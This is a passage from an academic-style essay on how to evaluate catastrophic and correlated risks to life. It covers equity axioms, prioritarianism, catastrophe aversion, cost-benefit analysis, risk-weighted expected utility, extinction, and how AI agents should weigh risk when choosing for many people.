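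The result doesn't hold in reverse, since a more catastrophic distribution of deaths need not come from more equal risks. Blanchet and colleagues compare three people with risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 to three people with risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The first group has the more catastrophic distribution of deaths, but neither group's risks are more equal than the other's, because the person in the most danger is in the first group and the safest person is in the second.

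"Equity" can also mean several things, even with only two people. Both can live, both can die, or either one can die alone. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, states six axioms about how to distribute a given number of expected deaths over these four outcomes, and works out the largest sets of axioms that can be accepted together. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, similarly examine axioms that compare whole distributions of deaths. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the eventual deaths. An evaluator who wants equal outcomes prefers people to share the same fate, which makes the number of deaths more variable. This preference also conflicts with catastrophe aversion, whether or not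 the risks are independent.

### How different evaluators rank the town's three policies

The standard deviation of the town's death toll, which measures how far the toll typically is from its average, is 0 with ten known victims, about 3.2 with independent risks and about 316 with the shared accident. The table gives the scores of five evaluators. Death counts as 0 and survival as 1. The three evaluators who dislike inequality all use square roots. The scores in different rows aren't comparable.

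| | Ten known victims | Independent risks | One shared accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Usual ex post prioritarian | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 9,990 | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 0.9980010 | 0.9980011 | 0.9990000 |
| Catastrophe-averse (minus the average of deaths squared) | −100 | −110 | −100,000 |

The utilitarian considers only the expected number of survivors. The usual ex post prioritarian ranks policies the same way because there are only two levels of utility. Taking the square root of utility could change how bad a death is compared with other losses, but every death would still count equally.

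The ex ante prioritarian prefers either way of sharing the risk to letting ten people face certain death, but doesn't care whether the deaths would occur together.

Under Fleurbaey's rule, the shared accident ranks highest because either everyone lives or everyone dies. With independent risks, about ten people die while the others live, which is almost as unequal as the case with ten known victims. Independent risks rank very slightly above that case because the number of deaths varies a little.

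The catastrophe-averse evaluator in the last row reverses this order. She squares the number of deaths, so she counts each additional death as worse than the last. She would let 316 known residents die for certain to prevent the 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident, because 316 squared is just under 100,000, the expected square of the accident's death toll. Even if she raised the number of deaths to the power 1.2 instead of 2, she would accept 31 certain deaths to prevent the accident's ten expected deaths.

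A catastrophe-averse evaluator also sometimes has to overrule residents who all agree. Suppose the town could replace the shared accident with independent risks by charging each resident a small fee. Each resident's chance of dying would stay the same, so if they care only about their own lives and money, they would all prefer to keep the money. The evaluator would make them pay anyway. If that is a mistake, an evaluator who follows Fleurbaey's rule makes the opposite one, since she would charge residents to turn independent risks into a shared accident.

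### Linked risks

If people's risks aren't independent, equalizing them need not make the death toll less predictable. The three people with enough protection for two could draw lots for it. Each would then have a 2/3 chance of survival, and exactly one would die. The town could also choose its ten victims by lot, so that everyone had a 1 in 1,000 risk and exactly ten people died. The ex ante prioritarian would give this policy 9,995 and the catastrophe-averse evaluator would give it −100, so each would rank it equal to her favourite of the original three policies. But officials can rarely arrange this, because even where they can ration protection by lot, as with a vaccine, they usually can't fix the number of deaths from a hazard such as an earthquake.

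Bernard and colleagues analyze the cases between these extremes. If two people's individual risks stay fixed, a higher correlation between them always makes the toll more catastrophic, because it raises the chance that both die. If the individual risks also change, the effect on how catastrophic the toll is depends on both changes.

In one of their examples, two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A policy then gives each of them a risk of 3/8. The result depends on how the new risks are linked:

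| After the change | Correlation | Chance that both die | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never die together | −0.6 | 0 | Less catastrophic |
| Slight negative link | −0.07 | 1/8 | The same |
| Independent | 0 | 9/64 | More catastrophic |
| They always die together | 1 | 3/8 | More catastrophic |

The policy makes the toll more catastrophic only if the new correlation is above about −0.07. Bernard and colleagues derive this threshold for any pair of risks by comparing the chance that both people die before and after the change. A change avoids Keeney's conflict only if it lowers the correlation far enough.

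A new technology can easily shift both factors in the same direction. Bernard and colleagues imagine a car navigation system that helps bad drivers more than good ones, which makes individual risks more equal. If a software bug could make the system fail in every car on the same day, the system would also link the drivers' risks.

With more than two people, correlations between pairs are not enough to measure catastrophic risk. In another of their examples, each pair among three people has a correlation of zero both before and after a change that makes the risks more equal. Before the change, there is a 2 in 16 chance of three deaths, 5 in 16 of two, 8 in 16 of one and 1 in 16 of none. Afterwards, there is a 12 in 16 chance of two deaths and a 4 in 16 chance of none. The variance rises from 5/8 to 6/8, but the chance that all three die falls to zero. An official who used the variance to measure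 catastrophic risk would say that it had grown, while one who worried about losing the whole group would say that it had disappeared.

### When nobody knows how the risks are linked

Officials may have a good estimate of each person's risk but little idea of how those risks are linked. In Blanchet and colleagues' example, this doesn't matter if the protection is (1, 1, 0), because exactly one person dies regardless. But if it is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), the possibilities range from a certainty of exactly one death to a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Uncertainty about probabilities is called ambiguity.

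They prove that one way of sharing protection is at least as equal as another if and only if it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows. If we randomly shuffle who gets which place in an unequal allocation, the number of deaths stays the same, but each person's risk becomes an average of the original risks. We can reach any more equal allocation by some shuffle of this kind, so a more equal allocation allows every distribution of deaths that the original did, and may allow new ones.

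Whether this is a reason against equality depends on the evaluator. In one common model, she takes a weighted average of her expected utilities under the worst and best possible distributions. Blanchet and colleagues show that such an evaluator will always welcome greater equality only if she puts all the weight on the best case or is risk prone about the number of deaths. She will always avoid ambiguity only if she puts all the weight on the worst case or is risk averse about deaths.

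In the town, for instance, a 1 in 1,000 risk for everyone could still result in exactly ten deaths, since the risks might be linked as they are in a lottery. For a catastrophe-averse evaluator, all the other possibilities are worse. If she considers only the worst case, she must treat equal risks as if they were the shared accident, so she would rather let ten known people die. That seems far too pessimistic for a danger such as an allergy, where we have good reason to think that one person's reaction doesn't cause another's. The argument has more force for earthquakes and epidemics, where the links are strong and hard to estimate.

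### Cost-benefit analysis

Most governments use cost-benefit analysis instead of these rules. They multiply the expected number of lives saved by a "value of a statistical life", which comes from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote their review. At that figure, preventing any of the town's three policies is worth $80 million.

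Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare cost-benefit analysis with three welfare functions on five properties. Their version of cost-benefit analysis uses each person's own willingness to pay rather than an average.

| | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian | Ex ante prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts more value on reducing a richer person's risk | Yes | Yes | Depends on the functions | Depends on the functions |
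| Puts more value on helping people in greater danger | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Values everyone's risk reduction equally | No | No | Only in special cases | No |
| Prefers more equal risks | Yes, at equal wealth | No | No | Yes, at equal wealth |
| Catastrophe-averse | No | No | No | No |

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth if they live and 0 if they die. The value of a statistical life is then 2c/p, where c is wealth and p is the chance of survival. If one person is four times as rich as another and equally safe, reducing the richer person's risk is worth four times as much in cost-benefit analysis and twice as much to a utilitarian. It is worth about 1.4 times as much to an ex post prioritarian who takes the square root of utility. An ex ante prioritarian who takes the logarithm of expected utility values both people's risk reductions equally.

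Cost-benefit analysis and logarithmic ex ante prioritarianism both give twice as much weight to someone with a 50% chance of survival as to an equally rich person who is almost sure to live. Cost-benefit analysis does so because money is worth less to people who are less likely to be alive to spend it, while prioritarianism does so because the person in danger has worse prospects.

When risks are equal, the cost-benefit finding that one large disaster is worse also depends on how analysts measure the policy's value to each person. It holds if they ask what change in wealth, without the policy, would be as good for that person as the policy. It can fail if they ask what change in wealth would cancel out the policy's effect on that person once it is in place.

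None of the four methods is catastrophe-averse, because each scores people separately. To make a method catastrophe-averse, Adler and colleagues add up people's utilities within each state, apply a concave function to the total, and then average over states. But they didn't find a welfare function with every property people might want.

Rheinberger and Treich show in a simple model that an evaluator who uses such a concave function will spend more on limiting the damage than a utilitarian would. But she will not necessarily spend more as the risk becomes more catastrophic, because that depends on the exact shape of the function.

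Some European regulators build catastrophe aversion into their rules. They limit how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people, and lower the limit faster than the number of deaths rises. For example, they might require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little basis in theory. The limits could still be justified if they reflect what the public wants.

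### What people choose for others

The experiments mostly suggest that people don't consider one large disaster worse than the same expected deaths spread out. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophes, three towards avoiding them, and three are mixed.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents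 were worse. In a Swedish survey about traffic safety, the general public also preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death, but public administrators were evenly split.

Other experiments are weaker evidence about attitudes to disasters than they seem. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who need a scarce serum. If they all get the same dose, each has a 10% risk of dying. If only the 50 northerners get it, they have a 5% risk and the southerners have a 15% risk. Ten deaths are expected either way, and all but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Equal doses are technically the more catastrophic option, but the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96, a difference nobody would notice. The participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. So the experiment shows that people care about equal treatment,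 but it shows very little about their attitude to disasters.

The main result on the other side has a similar problem. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it is better to lose one life for certain in a group of 100 or to expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. Of 118 participants, 100 chose the certain death. But nobody knew who would die, so participants could think of the certain death as a lottery in which everyone had the same 1 in 100 risk. Choosing it would then avoid the 26% chance of two or more deaths under independent risks without treating anyone unfairly. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants chose the independent risks.

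The wording of the question can also reverse people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. The safe programme would leave exactly 400 dead, while the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 22% chose the safe programme. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. In a later version that gave both descriptions, 43% did.

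The type of hazard may also matter. A study of energy policy found catastrophe aversion about nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. By one of his estimates, people treat an accident that kills ten as only about as bad as seven separate deaths. His participants said that a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but they regarded large ones as random. This suggests that their answers partly reflected whom they would blame, not only which outcome they thought was worse. And if people care less about each additional death only because they can't picture large numbers, as some psychologists believe, an impartial evaluator should correct that error.

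The studies therefore give regulators little support for catastrophe aversion, and no strong argument for the opposite attitude. Most of them involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people might feel differently about a disaster that ends a whole society. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. That is very plausible, but much of the difference comes from what would happen to the survivors, which even a utilitarian would count.

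### If everyone might die

Fishburn thought spreading risks out would be especially "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake". Bommier and Zuber (2008) quote this remark and develop the idea into a theory of how to weigh the interests of later generations in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, using a discount rate of 1 to 5% a year. One defence that treats all generations equally is that later generations may never exist. But justifying a 5% rate this way requires believing that the world will probably end within 14 years. Even a 1% rate implies a 50% chance that it will end within about 69 years.

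Bommier and Zuber instead weaken the Pareto principle, so that the evaluator has to follow people's preferences only when their risks are independent. She also treats generations impartially, ignores the welfare of the dead when comparing plans, and maximises expected utility. If a generation that never exists has a utility of 0, she must then either add up the generations' utilities or use

U = [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)(1 − εu₃)…] / ε

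where u₁ is the first generation's utility, and so on. If ε is positive, she is catastrophe-averse about the number of generations. If it is negative, she prefers generations to share the same fate.

With two generations, the formula becomes u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂. Suppose ε is 0.5, each generation has a utility of 1 if it exists, and the second has a 10% chance of never existing. A small gain for the second generation is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per unit. The same gain for the first is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because it counts in full if the second never exists. So the evaluator discounts the second generation's gain by 18%, while a utilitarian would discount it by 10%. She most wants to avoid an outcome in which the first generation makes sacrifices for people who never exist.

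When the world has a constant probability p of ending in each period, and every generation that exists has the same utility u, the discount rate is

p + (1 − p)εu

If p is 0.1% and εu is 2%, for example, the discount rate is about 2.1%. It stays close to 2% even if p is almost zero, because the end of the world is then very unlikely but more generations would be lost if it happened, and these two effects cancel out. If ε is negative, the discount rate is lower than p.

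Fleurbaey objected that catastrophe avoidance means preferring unequal results. Bommier and Zuber acknowledge this and give the example of an evaluator who would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two an even chance of existing.

Fishburn's remark may also have a simpler explanation. We may fear for the people who would come later. Imagine that the town's 10,000 residents are the only humans left, and that a million people will descend from them if the town survives. Independent risks would kill about ten residents and hardly affect the future. On average, the shared accident would also kill ten residents, but it would prevent 1,000 future lives as well. A utilitarian who counts those lives would think the shared accident is about a hundred times worse, even if she isn't catastrophe-averse.

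Bommier and Zuber's evaluator already counts later generations, so this fear can't justify the extra caution in their formula. Her caution actually makes the distant future matter less. If εu is 2%, the first 35 generations provide half the maximum value any future could have. She considers a future of 1,000 equally happy generations only about 15% better than a future of 100, whereas a utilitarian considers it ten times as good.

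## Should risks be combined within each person first or across people first?

Ana is cautious because each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the one before. Philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can also be cautious by giving a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. If that is reasonable, even an evaluator who adds up people's utilities can no longer satisfy both dominance and the Pareto principle.

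### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. If we list the utilities of its outcomes from worst to best as u₁, u₂ and so on, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The risk function r never falls as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance of happening gets a weight of only a quarter. The value of a gamble is then what you would expect to get if you played it twice and had to keep the worse result.

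In Buchak's example, someone has a dull job with a utility of 4 and could join a start-up. The start-up offers a 20% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a person who maximises expected utility joins. For someone with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so that person keeps the dull job.

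A more curved utility function could explain that choice too, but it can't explain a pattern found by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If people maximise expected utility, and getting nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, the first preference implies that $5 million has a utility below 1.1, and the second that it has a utility above 1.1. With r(p) = p², any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 fits both preferences. Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that missing out on a sure million brings extra regret, which should be included in the utilities, much as Broome counts Bob's lost chance.

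Buchak doesn't think every risk function is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but puts too much weight on the worst case.

### A cautious default

When we choose for someone else, Buchak thinks we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts her example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak would use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, so that the acquaintance couldn't reasonably complain that we had taken too big a risk. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies the same default to future people,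 whose attitudes we don't know.

Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, also argues that morality requires caution. He would combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected into a single risk function, giving extra weight to the cautious. In one of his cases, the leader of a roped party of hikers must decide whether to go on in bad weather and can't consult the others. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back if a few of them would rather do so.

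But people can also complain that we were too timid on their behalf. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that Buchak concedes this asymmetry and defends it only by appeal to cases. They think the cases are better explained by whether an option could seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the danger. The hike could, but a raffle ticket couldn't, and most of us see nothing wrong with giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the recipient may be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that if we want to take account of unknown attitudes, using the average of the reasonable ones would be more even-handed.

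Buchak also uses the cautious default to revise Harsanyi's argument about the impartial observer. Her observer has an equal chance of being each person but doesn't know her own attitude to risk, so she adopts the most cautious reasonable one. With two people and r(p) = p², the observer gives the worse-off person a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4. She therefore values utilities of 16 and 4 at 7, whereas Harsanyi's observer would value them at 10 and a Rawlsian at 4. Unlike a prioritarian, she bases the weights only on people's ranks. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects the assumption of equal chances, on which both Buchak's argument and Harsanyi's depend.

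### A toss that everyone would refuse

Suppose Cat and Dan both have the risk function r(p) = p². A coin toss would give one of them a utility of 4 and the other 0. Alternatively, both could have 1.5 for sure.

| | Cat and Dan if heads | Cat and Dan if tails | Value to each | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sure option | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

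An evaluator who adds across people first gets a total of 4 with the toss, whichever way the coin lands, and 3 without it. Neither total involves risk, so the risk function makes no difference. She therefore chooses the toss, which breaks the Pareto principle because Cat and Dan both prefer the sure option.

An evaluator who combines the risks within each person first values the toss at 1 + 1 = 2 and the sure option at 3, so she chooses the sure option. But the toss guarantees the larger total, so if she thinks a larger total is a better result, her choice violates dominance.

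The order makes no difference for Harsanyi's utilitarian, but it does when r is curved. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, trace many debates in economics, including the one about ex ante and ex post fairness, to this choice between combining the rows of a grid first or the columns first.

The order also determines what the evaluator is cautious about. These are the values of the town's three policies with r(p) = p², counting death as 0 and survival as 1:

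| | Ten known victims | Independent risks | One shared accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each person first | 9,990 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Across people first | 9,990 | 9,988 | 9,980 |

The first evaluator dislikes exposing people to risk, so she would rather let ten known people die than give all 10,000 a small chance of dying. The second doesn't care who is exposed, but dislikes an unpredictable death toll. She is only mildly catastrophe-averse. She would accept up to about 20 certain deaths to prevent the accident, while the evaluator who squares the number of deaths would accept 316.

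### Giving more weight to the worse off

Cat and Dan's toss causes no trouble for an evaluator who gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4 to the worse off and the better off. She values the result of the toss at 1, however the coin lands, and so agrees with Cat and Dan that 1.5 each is better. It might seem that treating inequality between people exactly like risk within a life restores harmony. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that it doesn't, using three policies whose results again depend on a fair coin:

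| | Cat and Dan if heads | Cat and Dan if tails | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20 and 20 | 50 and 10 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Policy 2 | 20 and 15 | 60 and 20 | 30 | 16.25 |
| Policy 3 | 10 and 20 | 50 and 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the evaluator combines across people first, policy 1 is worth 20 whatever happens. Policy 2 is worth 16.25 or 30, which her risk function reduces to about 19.7. She chooses policy 1, though Cat and Dan both prefer policy 2. They would prefer it whatever their attitudes to risk, because it gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level.

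If she combines within each person first, policy 3 is worth 20 and policy 2 is again worth about 19.7, so she chooses policy 3. But by her own standard, policy 2 gives a better result whether the coin lands heads (16.25 against 12.5) or tails (30 against 27.5).

Nebel argues that Buchak's observer does worse still, because she treats people and states as one lottery and can break either principle. For example, she values an equal chance of 10, 10, 20 or 20 at 12.50 and an equal chance of 9, 12, 19.5 or 19.5 at 12.56, so she prefers the second. Suppose the first lottery represents a policy that gives Cat 10 and Dan 20 for sure, and the second represents a policy that gives Cat 9 or 12 on a coin toss and Dan 19.5 for sure. Cat values her toss at 9.75, so both people prefer the first policy. Now suppose the first lottery represents a policy that gives both people 10 if the coin lands heads and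 20 if it lands tails. The second represents a policy that gives one person 9 and the other 12 on heads, and both 19.5 on tails. The first policy has the better result in each state, but the observer still chooses the second.

### A conflict that doesn't depend on how we value inequality

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case that makes trouble for any impartial way of ranking final results. A benefit can be large, small or absent:

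| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Cat | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy: Dan | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Cat | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy: Dan | Small | Small | Nothing |

Suppose a small benefit is worth 1 and a large one 10. With r(p) = p², Cat values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.981, while Dan values them at 0.001 and 0.0004. Both prefer the first. But in every column, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which. An evaluator who doesn't care who gets which benefit should find the results equally good in each column and so, it seems, the policies equally good too. If she made a third person pay to get the first policy instead of the second, she would find it hard to justify the charge to him.

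Four plausible claims therefore conflict. The first is that people's preferences about risk reflect what is best for them. The second is that those preferences can be cautious in the way Buchak allows. The third is that a policy is better if it is better for everyone it affects. The fourth is that the evaluator should be indifferent between policies with the same chances of the same patterns of benefits. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would give up the first claim. Cat's caution would then be a rational way to pursue her goals, but not a guide to what is best for her, and an evaluator would have little reason to defer to it unless the evaluator was Cat's legal proxy or elected representative.

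They acknowledge that one could instead reject the fourth claim and require impartiality only between people's prospects. An observer who applies a separate transformation to each person's attitude, as Grant and colleagues allow, could do this. This option seems better if the reason to defer to people is respect for them, whether or not deferring serves their interests.

A single attitude to risk for society is hard to construct even without Buchak's theory. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) assumes that society should become more cautious when its members do, and should prefer any prospect that everyone prefers. He proves that, for given preferences over sure outcomes, society must then always copy one particular person's attitude to risk.

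### What does respect require?

In the published version of his paper, Mogensen (2024) argues that anyone who accepts Buchak's default must combine risks within each person first. The default is meant to make our choices justifiable to each person, and if Cat and Dan both want the sure option, we can't justify the toss to either of them. But a consequentialist, who thinks that what we ought to do depends entirely on the value of outcomes, has to choose the toss if she measures that value by total welfare. Mogensen concludes that only people who reject consequentialism can defer to others' attitudes in this way.

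Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our choice of risk function. Morality may settle how good each outcome is, and evidence may settle the probabilities, but neither determines how cautious we should be, so we adopt the risk attitude of the people affected and then pursue the best total. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because, in a case like the toss, the option with the larger guaranteed total is best under any risk function. Cat and Dan's attitude therefore makes no difference to the choice, and it would be odd to tell them that we had respected it.

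### People who may never exist

Combining risks within each person first is difficult when a policy affects who will exist. A person's risk-weighted expected utility depends on how well off she is in every state, and in some states she may not exist. We could count her welfare in those states as 0. Some philosophers defend this, but Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist has a level of welfare. We could also consider only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would give us almost no guidance about the distant future.

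A third option is to add up the risk-weighted expected utilities of each possible population's members, assuming that population exists, and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen tests this rule on a case with three equally likely states. The people in it are called Cat, Dan and, here, a third person, Eve. Anyone not listed in a state doesn't exist in that state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
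|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra life | Cat 4, Eve 0 | Cat 10, Dan 0, Eve 0 | Cat 0, Dan 10 |
| With the extra life | Cat 4, Eve 0 | Cat 10, Dan 0, Eve 0 | Cat 0, Dan 10, Eve 1 |

The only difference is that Eve gets a life worth living in state 3. Without that life, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the rule gives 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. With it, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the rule first combines those two states within each person. Cat and Dan each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Eve has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. Their total is 5.25, and the overall value falls to about 4.56, even though the extra life is happy and makes nobody worse off.

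Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk in a fixed population and also gives acceptable results when the population varies. Adding across people first avoids this difficulty because every state has a definite total, but this order lets us overrule Cat and Dan.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can shape people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life in either the city or the suburbs, but each possible life would be slightly better in the suburbs. A child born in the suburbs would grow up cautious, and a different child, born in the city, would grow up bold. If the parents judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, even though both possible lives are slightly worse there.

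### Does caution count against preventing extinction?

Pettigrew challenges longtermism, the view that we should devote much of our effort to making a long happy future more likely. He argues that most ways of doing this also make a long miserable future more likely, though by less. Suppose a long happy future worth 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a long miserable one worth −100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and any other future, including early extinction, is worth about 0. The expected value is 0.099. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is about −0.0019, because the risk function cuts the happy future's weight to one in a million and nearly doubles the miserable one's. If preventing some extinction risk made both long futures 10% more likely, the expected value would rise to about 0.109, but the risk-weighted value would fall to about −0.0021, so a cautious evaluator with these numbers would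 rather make extinction more likely.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose that survival brings a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. Certain survival is then worth −2, so certain extinction, at 0, is better. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the value is about −7.0, and cutting that chance to 5% raises it to about −4.7. An evaluator who prefers certain extinction to certain survival can still welcome a small reduction in the chance of extinction, because extinction is the middle outcome and a chance of it takes weight away from the best outcome.

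Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the same feature to construct a strange case. Two planets face that gamble together, and humanity, on one of them, can end its own civilisation now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of also letting it prevent civilisation on the other. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though a cautious evaluator should apparently want to wait, since she thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet.

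They also have practical objections. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to turn a miserable future into a good or middling one than into extinction, so someone who fears misery could work against permanent tyranny or factory farming instead. Since people are very unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, the realistic routes to extinction involve things like war, which could also make a long future worse.

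Mogensen replies that Pettigrew's argument is aimed at people who want to maximise total welfare, and that such people have no reason to defer to anyone else's caution. This counters Pettigrew's appeal to the attitudes of those affected, but it doesn't help a utilitarian who is cautious herself.

### Machines that choose for many people

Combining separate decisions can remove risk from a total, just as combining across people does. Suppose Cat's utility equals her money, and she can bet on a fair coin that pays 200 for heads and costs 100 for tails. She values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and refuses it. But she would accept a package of 100 such independent bets, which she values at about 4,150. She would lose money overall only if she won 33 or fewer of them, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

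Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, finds the same structure in decisions by AI systems. An automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Compared with the sure rescue, the second option gains two lives or loses one, which is Cat's bet on a smaller scale. Thoma thinks many people would choose the sure rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer whose program will face 100 such choices can expect it to save 150 people if it always gambles, compared with 100 if it always chooses the sure rescue, and always gambling is almost certain to save more.

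Thoma calls the question of whose perspective the machine should take the moral proxy problem. The machine should sometimes be cautious if it acts for the individual user, but neutral about risk in each case if it acts for the designer or regulator. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) draws a similar contrast between AI agents that represent their users and agents that serve as off-the-shelf tools. According to Thoma, cautious machines will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall, while neutral ones will make choices that their users reject and may still feel responsible for.

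In arguing for neutrality, she explicitly assumes that the cases are independent. But copies of one program may share a flaw and so fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, a single coin toss settles all 100 of Cat's bets. The average gain is still 5,000, but the chance of an overall loss is now 50%, and the loss would be 10,000. Cat values this package at −2,500 and refuses it, just as she refuses a single bet.

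Even a small shared risk matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes every copy lose, and the bets are otherwise independent. The chance of an overall loss is then about 1.04%, more than 20 times as high as before. Running 10,000 copies would nearly eliminate the risk of an overall loss from ordinary bad luck, but the 1% chance of a fault would remain, and the resulting loss would be a hundred times larger. A cautious designer might still accept that risk, but she would have to judge it as one large gamble, and having many copies gives her no reason to be risk-neutral about it.

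## What if people disagree about how likely the catastrophe is?

So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Cat and Dan treat an even chance differently from a risk-neutral person, but they accept that it is an even chance. With a new technology or a rare disaster, people also disagree about the probabilities, and that disagreement can be hard to distinguish from a difference in caution.

### The same choice for different reasons

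Suppose a bet pays $100 if a dam holds this year. Cat thinks the dam has a 50% chance of holding, but she gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of only 25%, so she values the bet at $25. Someone who is neutral about risk but thinks the dam has only a 25% chance of holding also values it at $25. We can tell them apart by offering a bet that pays $100 if the dam fails. Cat values that bet at $25 too, while the other person values it at $75.

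This test can fail if money matters less after a disaster. Someone who thinks the dam has an even chance of failing, and that a dollar will be worth half as much to her if it does, will make the same bets as someone who thinks the chance is one in three and values dollars equally either way. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices, but his method assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on which state of the world comes about. Mongin and Pivato doubt this for extreme cases. If climate change nearly destroyed life on earth, for example, we might stop caring about differences in income distribution that matter to us now.

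The distinction between people's attitudes to risk and their probability estimates matters because an evaluator may owe more deference to the attitudes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013) argues that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose the town could dig a canal. The canal would either water the east side and flood the west side or do the reverse, depending on the rock underneath. Each side is 80% sure that it would gain.

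| | If the rock favours the east | If the rock favours the west | Gain each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| East side | 10 | −12 | 5.6 |
| West side | −12 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | 11.2 |

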